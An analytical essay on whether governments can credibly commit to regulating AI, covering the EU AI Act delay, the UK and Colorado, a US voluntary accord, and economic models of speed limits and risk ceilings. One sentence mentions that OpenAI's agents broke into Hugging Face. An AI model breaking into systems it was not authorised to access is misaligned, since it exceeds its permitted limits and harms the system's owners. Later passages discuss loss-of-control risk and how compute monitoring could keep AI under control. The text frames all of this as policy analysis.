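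On July 3, 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of major European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop," according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier turned them down the next day. "There is no pause," he said in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), because the deadlines were already law. But a journalist at the briefing pointed out that the standards were not expected until the summer of 2026. Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen had reportedly said that companies should have a year to comply after the standards were ready. Together, these statements implied that the rules would start in mid-2027, a year later than the date Regnier was defending. He replied that he had no exact timeline for the standards.

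Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) reports that in September another official told the European Parliament an overall moratorium was "not on the table." On November 19, the Commission proposed a delay. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the high-risk duties would start after a transition period, which would begin once the Commission had confirmed that standards or other support existed. A final deadline would apply even if the support never arrived. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) puts the extra time at up to 16 months.

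This left companies without a definite date, and CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* objected that the Commission could move the deadlines again. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose fixed dates instead. Their regulation came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to member states that were slow to set up national enforcement authorities. According to the preamble, keeping the original date would have made compliance much more expensive. The Commission had also found delays in appointing the bodies that assess whether systems comply. In November 2025, it was still preparing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, so some firms may not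 have known whether the duties applied to them.

### News, delay or different priorities?

The delay in the standards looks like new information. If someone had asked the EU's legislators in 2024 what should happen if the standards were not ready, they might well have agreed to an exception, and the Commission's 2025 proposal would have added one. The delay in setting up national authorities is harder to excuse, because that was the member states' responsibility. Their governments, which sit in the Council, gave firms more time partly because they had not done their own preparation. Procrastination by governments explains this better than regulatory hold-up by firms.

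The EU's priorities had also shifted. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) presents the changes as part of a wider effort to simplify European law and make the economy more competitive. *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, supports a delay partly because it would leave time to reconsider the content of the AI Act. If European leaders had come to care more about competitiveness than they did in 2024, they could have changed the plan without being present-biased or time inconsistent.

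The Commission estimated that its whole package of changes to the AI Act would save between €297 million and €433 million. It did no impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and that there were no real alternatives to compare. It also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the requirements would stay largely the same. But people would wait up to 16 months longer for the protection those requirements provide. A government might count the savings and overlook the delay because it is present-biased, but it might also do so because it puts competitiveness first.

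The chief executives also asked the EU to delay its duties on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. These duties were only a month away, but the EU let them start in August 2025. If governments postponed rules mainly because the burden was close, the EU would probably have postponed these first. The Commission was about to publish a code of practice to help developers comply, so the availability of guidance seems to have mattered more than the date.

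The EU promised most of the high-risk duties again, which fits both present bias and hold-up. Under hold-up, a regulator that still wants firms to prepare has to give them another deadline. To avoid further delays, the EU now requires the Commission to have the supporting material ready in time. The Commission has until September 2, 2027, to publish guidance on how firms should monitor their systems after selling them, only three months before the first duties begin.

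### A British law without a date

Britain's promise was much vaguer. Before the July 2024 election, Labour's manifesto proposed "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models," as quoted by Leonard in *King's Speech promises regulation of 'the most powerful AI technologies'*. Labour won, then softened the promise in its first King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative plans. The government would now "seek to establish the appropriate legislation," according to Edwards and Bond in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. The speech named no AI bill and gave no date.

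The King's Speech of May 13, 2026, did not include an AI bill either (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). DLA Piper's *UK The King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026) explains that the government had chosen to deal with AI through reforms to particular sectors. One of the announced bills would let businesses test new products, including AI, in controlled environments called sandboxes. This may help regulators learn about AI, but it does not replace binding rules for the most powerful models.

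The usual form of regulatory hold-up does not apply here, because developers faced no deadline and could not have held back preparations for duties that nobody had written down. The government, however, faced the parliamentary time and political effort a bill would take whenever it planned its legislation. A present-biased government might keep putting off this effort, but it would probably also keep promising a bill for the next session. The 2026 speech contained no such promise, so a change of policy seems more likely.

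The expectations account could still apply if the prospect of a law encouraged developers to voluntarily let officials test new models. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, quote an anonymous expert who complained, around the time Labour took office, that developers had not given Britain the early access for testing they had promised. The complaint suggests that the government had something to gain from threatening legislation, but not that the threat worked.

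### Colorado changes the date, then the law

Colorado's AI Act required companies that developed or used high-risk AI to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment of people by automated systems. Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the Act when he signed it in 2024, and he asked the legislature to revisit it before it took effect in February 2026. Legislators could not agree on changes in their 2025 regular session, and in a special session they agreed only to postpone the Act until June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026).

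On May 14, 2026, weeks before the Act was due to take effect, Polis signed a law that replaced it. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the original Act will therefore never apply. IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the requirements for companies to run risk management programs and assess the impact of their systems. Instead, developers must disclose matters such as harmful uses of their systems and the kinds of data they trained them on. The law also gives consumers rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It is due to start on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays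 it.

In the first change, the legislature kept the duties and moved the date. This looks like present bias, but a deadlock could produce the same result. Legislators who cannot agree on whether to keep a law or rewrite it may still agree to wait, even if none of them gives extra weight to the present.

The second change is harder to attribute to present bias, because Colorado did not promise the same duties again. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) links the new law to scrutiny from Polis and the federal government. Polis had wanted changes since 2024, so his position was fairly consistent. Pressure from Washington may have changed the legislature's choices, which would be a change in circumstances rather than time inconsistency.

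According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado because of the original Act. A company that can leave can make enforcement expensive even if it is ready to comply. It can comply in another state and still threaten to take its jobs elsewhere. This differs from hold-up on the flood plain, where the households have leverage because they cannot easily move.

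Still, companies in Colorado had good reason to delay their preparations. They knew the governor wanted to change the law before it took effect, and those that waited avoided paying for assessments the state no longer requires. A company that prepared early would have wasted some of that money, although its work might still help it comply with the new law or reduce discrimination.

### What firms' preparations could tell us

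To tell whether firms held back because they expected a delay, we would need to know what they would have done if they had expected none. Missing standards make this harder to judge, because they make preparation more expensive and a delay more likely.

Suppose a firm can prepare for a new duty at a cost of 10 if the standards are ready. Without them, it has to guess what they will require, which raises the cost to 15. If it waits and the deadline holds, rushed work and lost sales will cost it 25. If it waits and the government postpones the duty, it can comply later for 7. With *q* as the chance of a postponement, the average cost of waiting is

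25(1 − q) + 7q = 25 − 18q

| Chance of postponement | Average cost of waiting | If standards are ready | If standards are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19.6 | Prepares | Prepares |
| 70% | 12.4 | Prepares | Waits |
| 90% | 8.8 | Waits | Waits |

If the firm sees a 30 percent chance of delay, it prepares even without standards. At 70 percent, it waits only if the standards are missing. At 90 percent, it waits even if it has them. In the 70 percent case, an investigator who found the firm unprepared might blame the missing standards or the expected delay, and would be partly right either way.

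Dated records of firms' compliance spending could help separate these causes. In Europe, an investigator could compare spending before and after the Commission ruled out a pause in July 2025, and again after it proposed a delay in November. The standards were unfinished throughout, so if firms cut spending sharply in November, it would more likely be because they expected a postponement. A better test would compare work that depended on the standards with work that did not, such as listing the AI systems a firm used or training staff to supervise them. If firms also put off this second kind of work, missing standards would be a weaker excuse.

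But evidence that firms expected a delay would not be enough to distinguish hold-up from present bias, because firms also have a reason to wait if they know that a government tends to put off costs. The investigator also has to ask why the government gave way. Under hold-up, it would have enforced the rule if most firms had been ready. A present-biased government might have postponed the rule even then, because it would still have faced other immediate costs, such as setting up an enforcement agency. Internal forecasts of what enforcement would cost at different levels of preparation would be especially useful.

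The European preamble mainly cites unfinished work by standards organizations and member states, not firms' refusal to prepare. Deliberate hold-up by firms is therefore less likely to be the main cause, but it remains possible. Companies help write the standards, so those that wanted a delay could have had some influence over the pace of the work. Records of who slowed the drafting, and why, would show whether they used that influence.

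A firm might also respond to a deadline by rushing its product to market instead of making it comply. This could work under the European rules, which exempt further copies of a high-risk system if the firm first sold that type and model before a cutoff date and has not significantly changed its design. Low compliance spending alone therefore does not show that a firm ignored the deadline, since it may have sold early because it expected the deadline to hold.

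### Do people expect governments to restrict AI?

Even before the EU postponed its AI rules, European experts doubted that governments would severely restrict advanced AI. In 2024, Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 specialists to a two-round Policy Delphi, a type of survey that explores disagreements among experts. Twenty-two answered the first round, mostly academics, policymakers and people from think tanks and other nonprofits.

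Just under half of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models in the next few years. Another 41 percent were neutral, and only 9 percent thought it likely. Nearly half considered such restrictions desirable and about a quarter considered them undesirable, so their doubts did not come from opposition to the idea.

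Four-fifths also expected AI to develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, but they did not agree on whether the EU's AI Office would become a powerful enforcement agency. In the second round, 84 percent said it was important to give the AI Office and national authorities enough resources for enforcement. This was the factor they rated highest for keeping European regulation effective as AI changes.

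The panel is too small to represent European experts, and only two of the first-round respondents worked in industry. On larger models, the experts also predicted what would happen, not whether they would believe a government that promised a restriction. Someone may think a strict law is unlikely to pass but expect a government to enforce it if it does. The beliefs of developers and investors after such a promise would matter more for the expectations account.

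Lawyers who advise companies do not treat the postponements as the end of regulation. The National Law Review (2026) warns businesses against reading the European delay as a broad pause. LawFuel advises companies to assume that Colorado's new law will start in January 2027, even though its enforcement depends on further rules and a court case. This advice may reflect caution more than confidence that the rules will take effect, because a law firm risks more by telling a client that it can ignore a deadline than by telling it to prepare unnecessarily.

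The second of the Commission's two denials in 2025 left room for a partial delay, but a firm that had relied on the first may have spent money earlier than it needed to. So if the standards are late again in 2027, another denial will probably persuade fewer firms.

### An accord that binds nobody

In the United States, President Trump chose a voluntary agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On September 29, 2026, he and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding," NDTV Profit reports, but nobody can enforce it in court.

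The accord therefore protects much less against a change of mind than the European law did. To move its deadlines, the EU had to negotiate a new regulation and publish its reasons. A company that signed the accord can stop following it without asking anyone, and outsiders may not notice. Announcements of this kind did little to help the central banks in Duffy and Heinemann's experiment. Most of the experts in Ojanen and colleagues' study would probably be skeptical of the accord too, since 80 percent of those in the second round opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation in Europe.

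A voluntary accord can still affect behavior if breaking it is embarrassing. The auditors would have to publish their findings, so that employees, customers and legislators could see which companies had stopped complying.

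## Can a rule slow AI without giving anyone a reason to abandon it later?

The promises in the flood-plain and pause examples fail because they require the government to do something it will not want to do when the time comes. A rule would avoid this problem if the regulator still wanted to follow it at every later date, even if completely free to change it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, prove that such a rule exists for a regulator facing a firm with a new and possibly dangerous technology.

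### A firm that knows more than its regulator

In each period of the model, the firm decides how far to scale up the technology, by developing it further or deploying it more widely. It can never scale back down. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and at first nobody knows which. Scaling up increases society's gain if the technology is beneficial and its loss if the technology is harmful.

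People learn about the technology by doing, because a larger scale reveals effects that a smaller one did not. They also learn by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear at any scale. Learning by doing risks taking a dangerous technology too far to undo, while waiting delays the benefits of a good one. In the model, a later discovery can also change how people interpret earlier results.

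The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and perhaps much more. It is more willing to take risks than society would like, because it bears too little of the harm or gets too much of the gain. The regulator doesn't know how strong this tendency is. The regulator can tax the firm differently at every scale and date, or forbid a scale.

Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each policy by its worst case, which is the combination of knowledge and preferences in the firm that would leave society worst off under that policy. They look for the policy that leaves society best off in its own worst case.

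They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may have scaled the technology by each date. The firm may not exceed the cap, and it pays nothing while it stays at or below it. The regulator adjusts the cap as it learns but never lowers it, because the firm could not scale back anyway.

### A two-year example

Suppose a technology has three levels and is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. After one year, everyone learns which it is. The invented figures below are society's yearly payoffs.

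| Level | If beneficial | If harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | −2 |
| 2 | 10 | −20 |

A regulator that controlled the technology itself would start at level 1, for an average payoff of 2 in the first year. In the second year, it would move a beneficial technology to level 2 and gain 10, or remain stuck at level 1 with a harmful one and lose 2. The total is

2 + ½ × 10 − ½ × 2 = 6

Starting at level 0 would bring 5, and starting at level 2 would lose 10.

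Now suppose a firm controls the technology, receives all of the gain and bears only a tenth of the harm. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, going straight to level 2 is worth 8 to it and starting at level 1 is worth 7.8, so it goes straight to level 2. The regulator can prevent this by capping the technology at level 1 for the first year. In the second year, the regulator raises the cap to level 2 after good news and leaves it at level 1 after bad news.

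The firm may already know the truth from private tests, however, so the regulator has to consider both possibilities.

| First-year rule | Society's payoff if the firm knows no more than the regulator | Society's payoff if the firm already knows the truth |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | −10 | 10 |
| Cap at level 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Cap at level 0 | 5 | 5 |

Having no cap would be best if the firm were well informed but disastrous if it were ignorant. A cap at level 1 guarantees society at least 6. An informed firm delivers more than that because it keeps a harmful technology at level 0 without being told to.

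In this example, people learn only by waiting. If reaching level 1 revealed the truth at once, the regulator could respond to good news by raising the cap to 2 during the first year, and the payoff with an ignorant firm would rise from 6 to 8.

### Why the regulator has nothing to take back

The first theorem states that the regulator gets the best possible worst case by setting the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. No policy can guarantee more than this, because the firm might know nothing the regulator doesn't, and then the regulator could do no better than to choose every step itself. The harder part of the proof shows that a firm with private knowledge never makes the outcome worse. Under the cap, the firm can depart from the regulator's path only by going more slowly, and a firm that likes risk more than society does will slow down only for a reason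 that is also good for society.

In their second theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator who can change its mind. They call a policy time consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no other policy from that point on would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. They prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that also gives the best worst case.

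A policy can fail the test in three ways. The firm may change its behavior to influence what the regulator does next. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this to the Coase conjecture, in which customers delay buying a durable product because they know the seller will later cut its price. A policy can also lose its purpose when the regulator learns enough to rule out the kind of firm the policy was meant to guard against. And as the technology spreads, the regulator may no longer want to do what it announced. The pause threat described earlier fails for this last reason, because it works only if the government never reconsiders it.

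A small change to the example shows why other policies fail. Suppose the regulator keeps the same cap but charges the firm 1 if it stays at level 0 in the first year, to encourage development. An ignorant firm would have gone to level 1 anyway, so the policy still guarantees 6. But a firm that knows the technology is harmful now also goes to level 1, because its share of two years of harm is only 0.4, less than the fee. The fee therefore removes the advantage of dealing with an informed firm. The regulator can only gain by dropping the fee, so the policy is not time consistent.

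The regulator has no reason to abandon the speed limit later, because it never announces anything just to influence earlier choices. After good news in the example, lowering the cap would leave society worse off by 4. After bad news, raising it could not help. Kydland and Prescott argued that optimal control theory suits only a game against nature, and here the regulator can plan as if it were playing one. Their distinction between rules and discretion also doesn't matter here, because a regulator choosing afresh at each date would set the same cap. The regulator therefore doesn't have to commit itself to future caps, although it must be able to enforce them on the firm.

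To pass this test, a rule only has to be one where any alternative that does better against some firms does worse against others. A regulator that came to think one kind of firm much more likely than the rest could still prefer a different policy.

### What the theorem leaves out

The firm's payoff in this model always rises and falls with society's. Once everybody knows the technology is harmful, the firm doesn't want to expand it either, however little of the harm it bears. The model leaves out companies that could profit from a product they knew to be dangerous, and fear of such companies is a common reason for wanting regulation.

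In the model, the regulator can also see how far the firm has scaled the technology and can enforce the cap perfectly. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide them and how anyone would monitor them. AI has no single obvious scale to cap. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but better training methods let a company build a more capable model with the same amount of it.

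The analysis covers one firm and one regulator, with no rival country. If a foreign laboratory unexpectedly speeds up, the regulator can treat this as new information and move the cap. But a foreign government may speed up because it expects the regulator to give way under pressure. The regulator's expected policy then affects the foreign government's earlier choice, which the regulator cares about, so Kydland and Prescott's problem returns.

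Regulatory hold-up could return in a similar way. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their results to a technology that may become safer with time, for example through safety research, but the firm doesn't choose how much of that research to do. If the firm did, it might neglect the research in the hope that the regulator would raise the cap anyway. The regulator would keep the cap low for an unprepared firm only if it preferred the slower pace at that point, which was also necessary for the pause threat to be credible.

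Finally, the theorem assumes that the regulator discounts the future exponentially. Holding a cap down requires a sacrifice now and brings information later, and a present-biased regulator puts off that kind of sacrifice. The theorem therefore offers a remedy for some of the problems in the expectations account, but not for present bias.

### Rules that fix risk, dates or compute

Other proposals would limit risk directly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favors having independent assessors enforce a maximum level of risk, such as a 1 percent chance per month that a company causes an existential catastrophe. It concedes that this would take longer to prepare and might be hard to do competently.

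In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines whether a government could promise both such a ceiling and a limit on how long it delays AI. The paper models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models and research on safety. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from every later model, but the regulator has to write its rule before anyone knows how productive this research is.

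The model measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month of losing control of AI for good. If the monthly hazard stays at *h* for *n* months, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is

1 − e^(−*nh*)

A ceiling on the monthly hazard can sound strict and still allow a lot of risk if it applies for long enough. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent over a year and 26 percent over 30 months.

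In Gan's scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed. The deadline allows another 12 months, about as long as a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits. If safety research is as productive as Gan's central estimate, meeting the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety. Only 30 months are available, so the government can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as estimated.

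If the true figure were 50 percent, the safety work would take at least 34.4 months, and the government would have to break one of its promises. It should say in advance which one it would break. Otherwise, a laboratory that expected the government to abandon the ceiling would have less reason to make its safety research succeed, much like the car industry in Yao's model.

The policy that Gan finds most useful starts with safety research alone and then follows the full-speed development path, only later. Computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, so a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves more for safety. If safety research is just productive enough for both promises to be kept under this policy, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent at full speed to 8 percent. Customers lose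 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, and the entire loss occurs in the first two years.

The promise would be very hard to keep during those two years, because the rule would hurt customers first, while most of the protection would come later, when the laboratory built its most dangerous models. Gan assumes that the regulator commits to the rule, so the model doesn't show whether a regulator would keep to it.

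Gan compares the ceiling with five rules that tell a laboratory how to use its computing power.

| Rule | What it fixes | What it leaves uncertain | What inspectors must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ceiling | Monthly chance of catastrophe | Development dates | The risk itself |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Division of computing power | Risk | What each computation is for |
| Minimum share for safety, taken from customers | Safety research's share | Risk | What each computation is for |
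| Pause, with everything going to customers | No research on models | Risk | That no computer trains or improves a model |
| Pause, with research moved to safety | No research on more capable models | Risk | That "safety" work really is safety work |
| Lag on models used for research | Age of the model that researchers may use | Risk | Which model they use |

The ceiling limits danger, which people care about most, but inspectors can only estimate it, so the ceiling has the same weakness as Anthropic's ambiguous tests. A rule based on a model's age is much easier to check, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on danger.

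A fixed share of computing power for safety research might be easier to sustain. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research, with more of it moved early, could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Customers would give up the equivalent of about 2.1 months of service. Moving more at the start also leaves less of the burden for later, which helps a government that doubts its own resolve.

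Gan also tests what a regulator loses by choosing a constant share before it knows how well safety research works. For the rules tested, the loss is small unless safety research also makes models more capable. If it does, the regulator cannot tell in advance how large the loss will be, and some freedom to adjust becomes more valuable.

All these percentages come from a scenario that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments. They show how the rules compare under those judgments and are not forecasts of catastrophe.

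### Paying to break a rule

A government that needs to bind itself to a rule can still allow exceptions. In 1989 the economists Robert Flood and Peter Isard proposed that a central bank follow a simple rule in normal times and depart from it in extreme circumstances, accepting a penalty when it does. The penalty has to be large enough to deter the bank from breaking the rule in normal times but small enough for the bank to accept in an emergency.

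In the earlier pause example, the government's payoff is 2 if it pauses laboratories that lack safeguards and 4 if it doesn't. Suppose that calling off the pause lowers its payoff by 3, perhaps because it must win a vote that it would rather avoid. Not pausing then gives it only 1, so it carries out its threat. But if a foreign attack makes advanced AI urgently necessary and lowers the payoff from a pause to −10, the government accepts the loss of 3 and calls the pause off.

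The laboratories know that this could happen. If they put the chance of an emergency at 10 percent, doing without safeguards is worth on average

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

They get 7 if they install the safeguards, so they still do. The threat would work until the chance of an emergency exceeded two-thirds.

If the government must pay to call off a pause, nobody has to define an emergency beforehand, because its willingness to pay shows how serious it thinks the situation is. Anthropic's 2023 exception for extreme emergencies relied on a description instead, and the company later widened the exception. But a price can become outdated too. If businesses come to depend on AI and the gain from calling off a pause in ordinary times grows from 2 to 5, a price of 3 will no longer deter the government from doing so.

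In a 1992 model by Susanne Lohmann, a political economist, a government appoints an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can overrule the banker, but only at some loss to itself. The banker sets policy freely in normal times and, in extreme ones, gives way just enough to avoid being overruled, so the government never incurs that loss. An agency that set limits on the pace of AI development might behave the same way toward a legislature. An outsider could then mistake its concessions for weakness, even though they were part of the design.

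### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November he proposed five principles for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a column hostile to the plan, summarizes them in some detail:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally.
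2. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test models and could block both their release and their internal use.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
4. Companies would have to observe the waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days described earlier.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without adequate safety and security.

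Anthropic's earlier framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed giving the government power to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. The new principles would extend that power to training and internal use.

The waiting period resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule in the most important respect. It is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps to build the next one. That benefit is still to come when the wait begins, so a patient regulator has a reason to enforce the wait. By contrast, a threat to pause unprepared laboratories has already worked or failed by the time the government must carry it out.

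But a waiting period sets a minimum time between models, while the theorem concerns how far a technology can advance in a given time. A company that waited 90 days after each new model could still produce about four models a year. If each one doubled some measure of capability, that measure would rise 16-fold over the year, and if each quadrupled it, 256-fold. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI makes a similar objection in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, saying that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The fifth principle comes closer to a speed limit because its thresholds are based on what the models can do.

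The theorem's cap also responds to evidence. Under Amodei's proposal, an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The agency would also need the power to shorten it; otherwise, good news about safety would give companies and legislators a reason to repeal the law.

Enforcement would depend heavily on the evaluators. Anthropic exempts safety work from its own 14-day wait, and the law would probably contain similar narrow exceptions. Gan's work suggests these could cause a lot of trouble, because inspectors would have to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and some research does both. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to admit evaluators, but the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has provided the full access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property.

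In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator wants what is best for society and can use the evidence it has. Critics of Amodei's plan doubt that real regulators would meet either condition. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objects in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that the proposal does nothing to ensure that officials act well. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to judge reliably how dangerous an AI model will be, so regulators might end up approving dangerous work, Common Dreams reports. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator is protected against its own ignorance because it starts with a low cap and waits, but an agency that had to approve any AI model it couldn't prove dangerous would not have that protection.

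Foreign competition is the law's largest weakness. The law would bind only American companies, as Hot Air points out, and Amodei himself thinks their models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every 90-day wait delayed American progress by 90 days and Chinese laboratories did not slow down, two to four waits would use up the lead. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models. Amodei also wants stricter export controls to slow China down. Still, each wait would shrink the lead and make the next wait harder to accept, and a legislature that foresaw this might doubt that the rule would last.

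Anthropic's steps don't show whether it would accept such a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments. Charlie Bullock of the research organization LawAI wrote on social media that the company "has to be judged on the basis of its actions," Common Dreams reports. He said the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted would have stopped the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Amodei now says he will make the five principles one of his top priorities and that states should remain largely free to go further. If Anthropic supports a bill containing those principles, it will help create a restriction that it cannot later withdraw alone.

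### Keeping the option to decide later

Some economists see a stronger case for letting AI spread and responding to problems as they appear. Joshua Gans studied in 2025 how quickly society should adopt AI when it learns about the harms through use. As Li Gan summarizes the result, such learning generally favors faster adoption, since slower adoption also delays the evidence. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman had earlier found that adoption should be gradual if people learn as time passes. The disagreement is largely about whether evidence comes from use or from the passage of time, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's model includes both.

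Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Their judgment fits Karnofsky's argument that nobody can specify in advance when a pause will be right. It also shows the limits of learning from use, which works only if small-scale problems give warning before the technology reaches a scale nobody can reverse.

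Discretion also requires that the government still be able to act when it decides to. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that it may lose this ability. He starts from a plan in which governments ban training runs above a certain size, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers and check one another's compliance. He lists 15 developments that could make such a plan much harder or impossible, and classes five as almost impossible to reverse, including the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model and the continued improvement of training methods.

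Better methods steadily reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a threefold to a 60-fold reduction per year. Suppose that a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today. After four years at the slower rate, a developer could train it with about 1,200 chips. After two years at the faster rate, about 28 would be enough. A government that waited for clear evidence might then have far too many small groups of chips to watch.

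Once a dangerous model exists, restricting training is no longer enough. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Even if its developer deleted it, they might be unable to prove to another country that no copy remained. Control also depends on tracing chips, which would be harder if they spread widely or more countries learned to make them.

These arguments are about what could happen, and Barnett gives no date for the point of no return. He recommends caution because nobody may recognize that point in advance. A skeptic could reply that the same reasoning would justify restrictions at any time. Barnett's reasoning is more persuasive as a case for building the means of control than for using them immediately. Fist and Khan, two policy researchers at the Institute for Progress, take the same position in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. They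 want the United States to take steps now that would make it possible to slow AI later but would have few downsides if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

Preparation of this kind could also make the threat of a pause more credible to companies. In the earlier example, five laboratories saw a 30 percent chance that the government would carry out its threat, and only two installed safeguards. If inspectors and chip monitoring raised that chance to 60 percent, the most a laboratory would pay for safeguards would rise from 2.7 to 5.4, and all five would install them.
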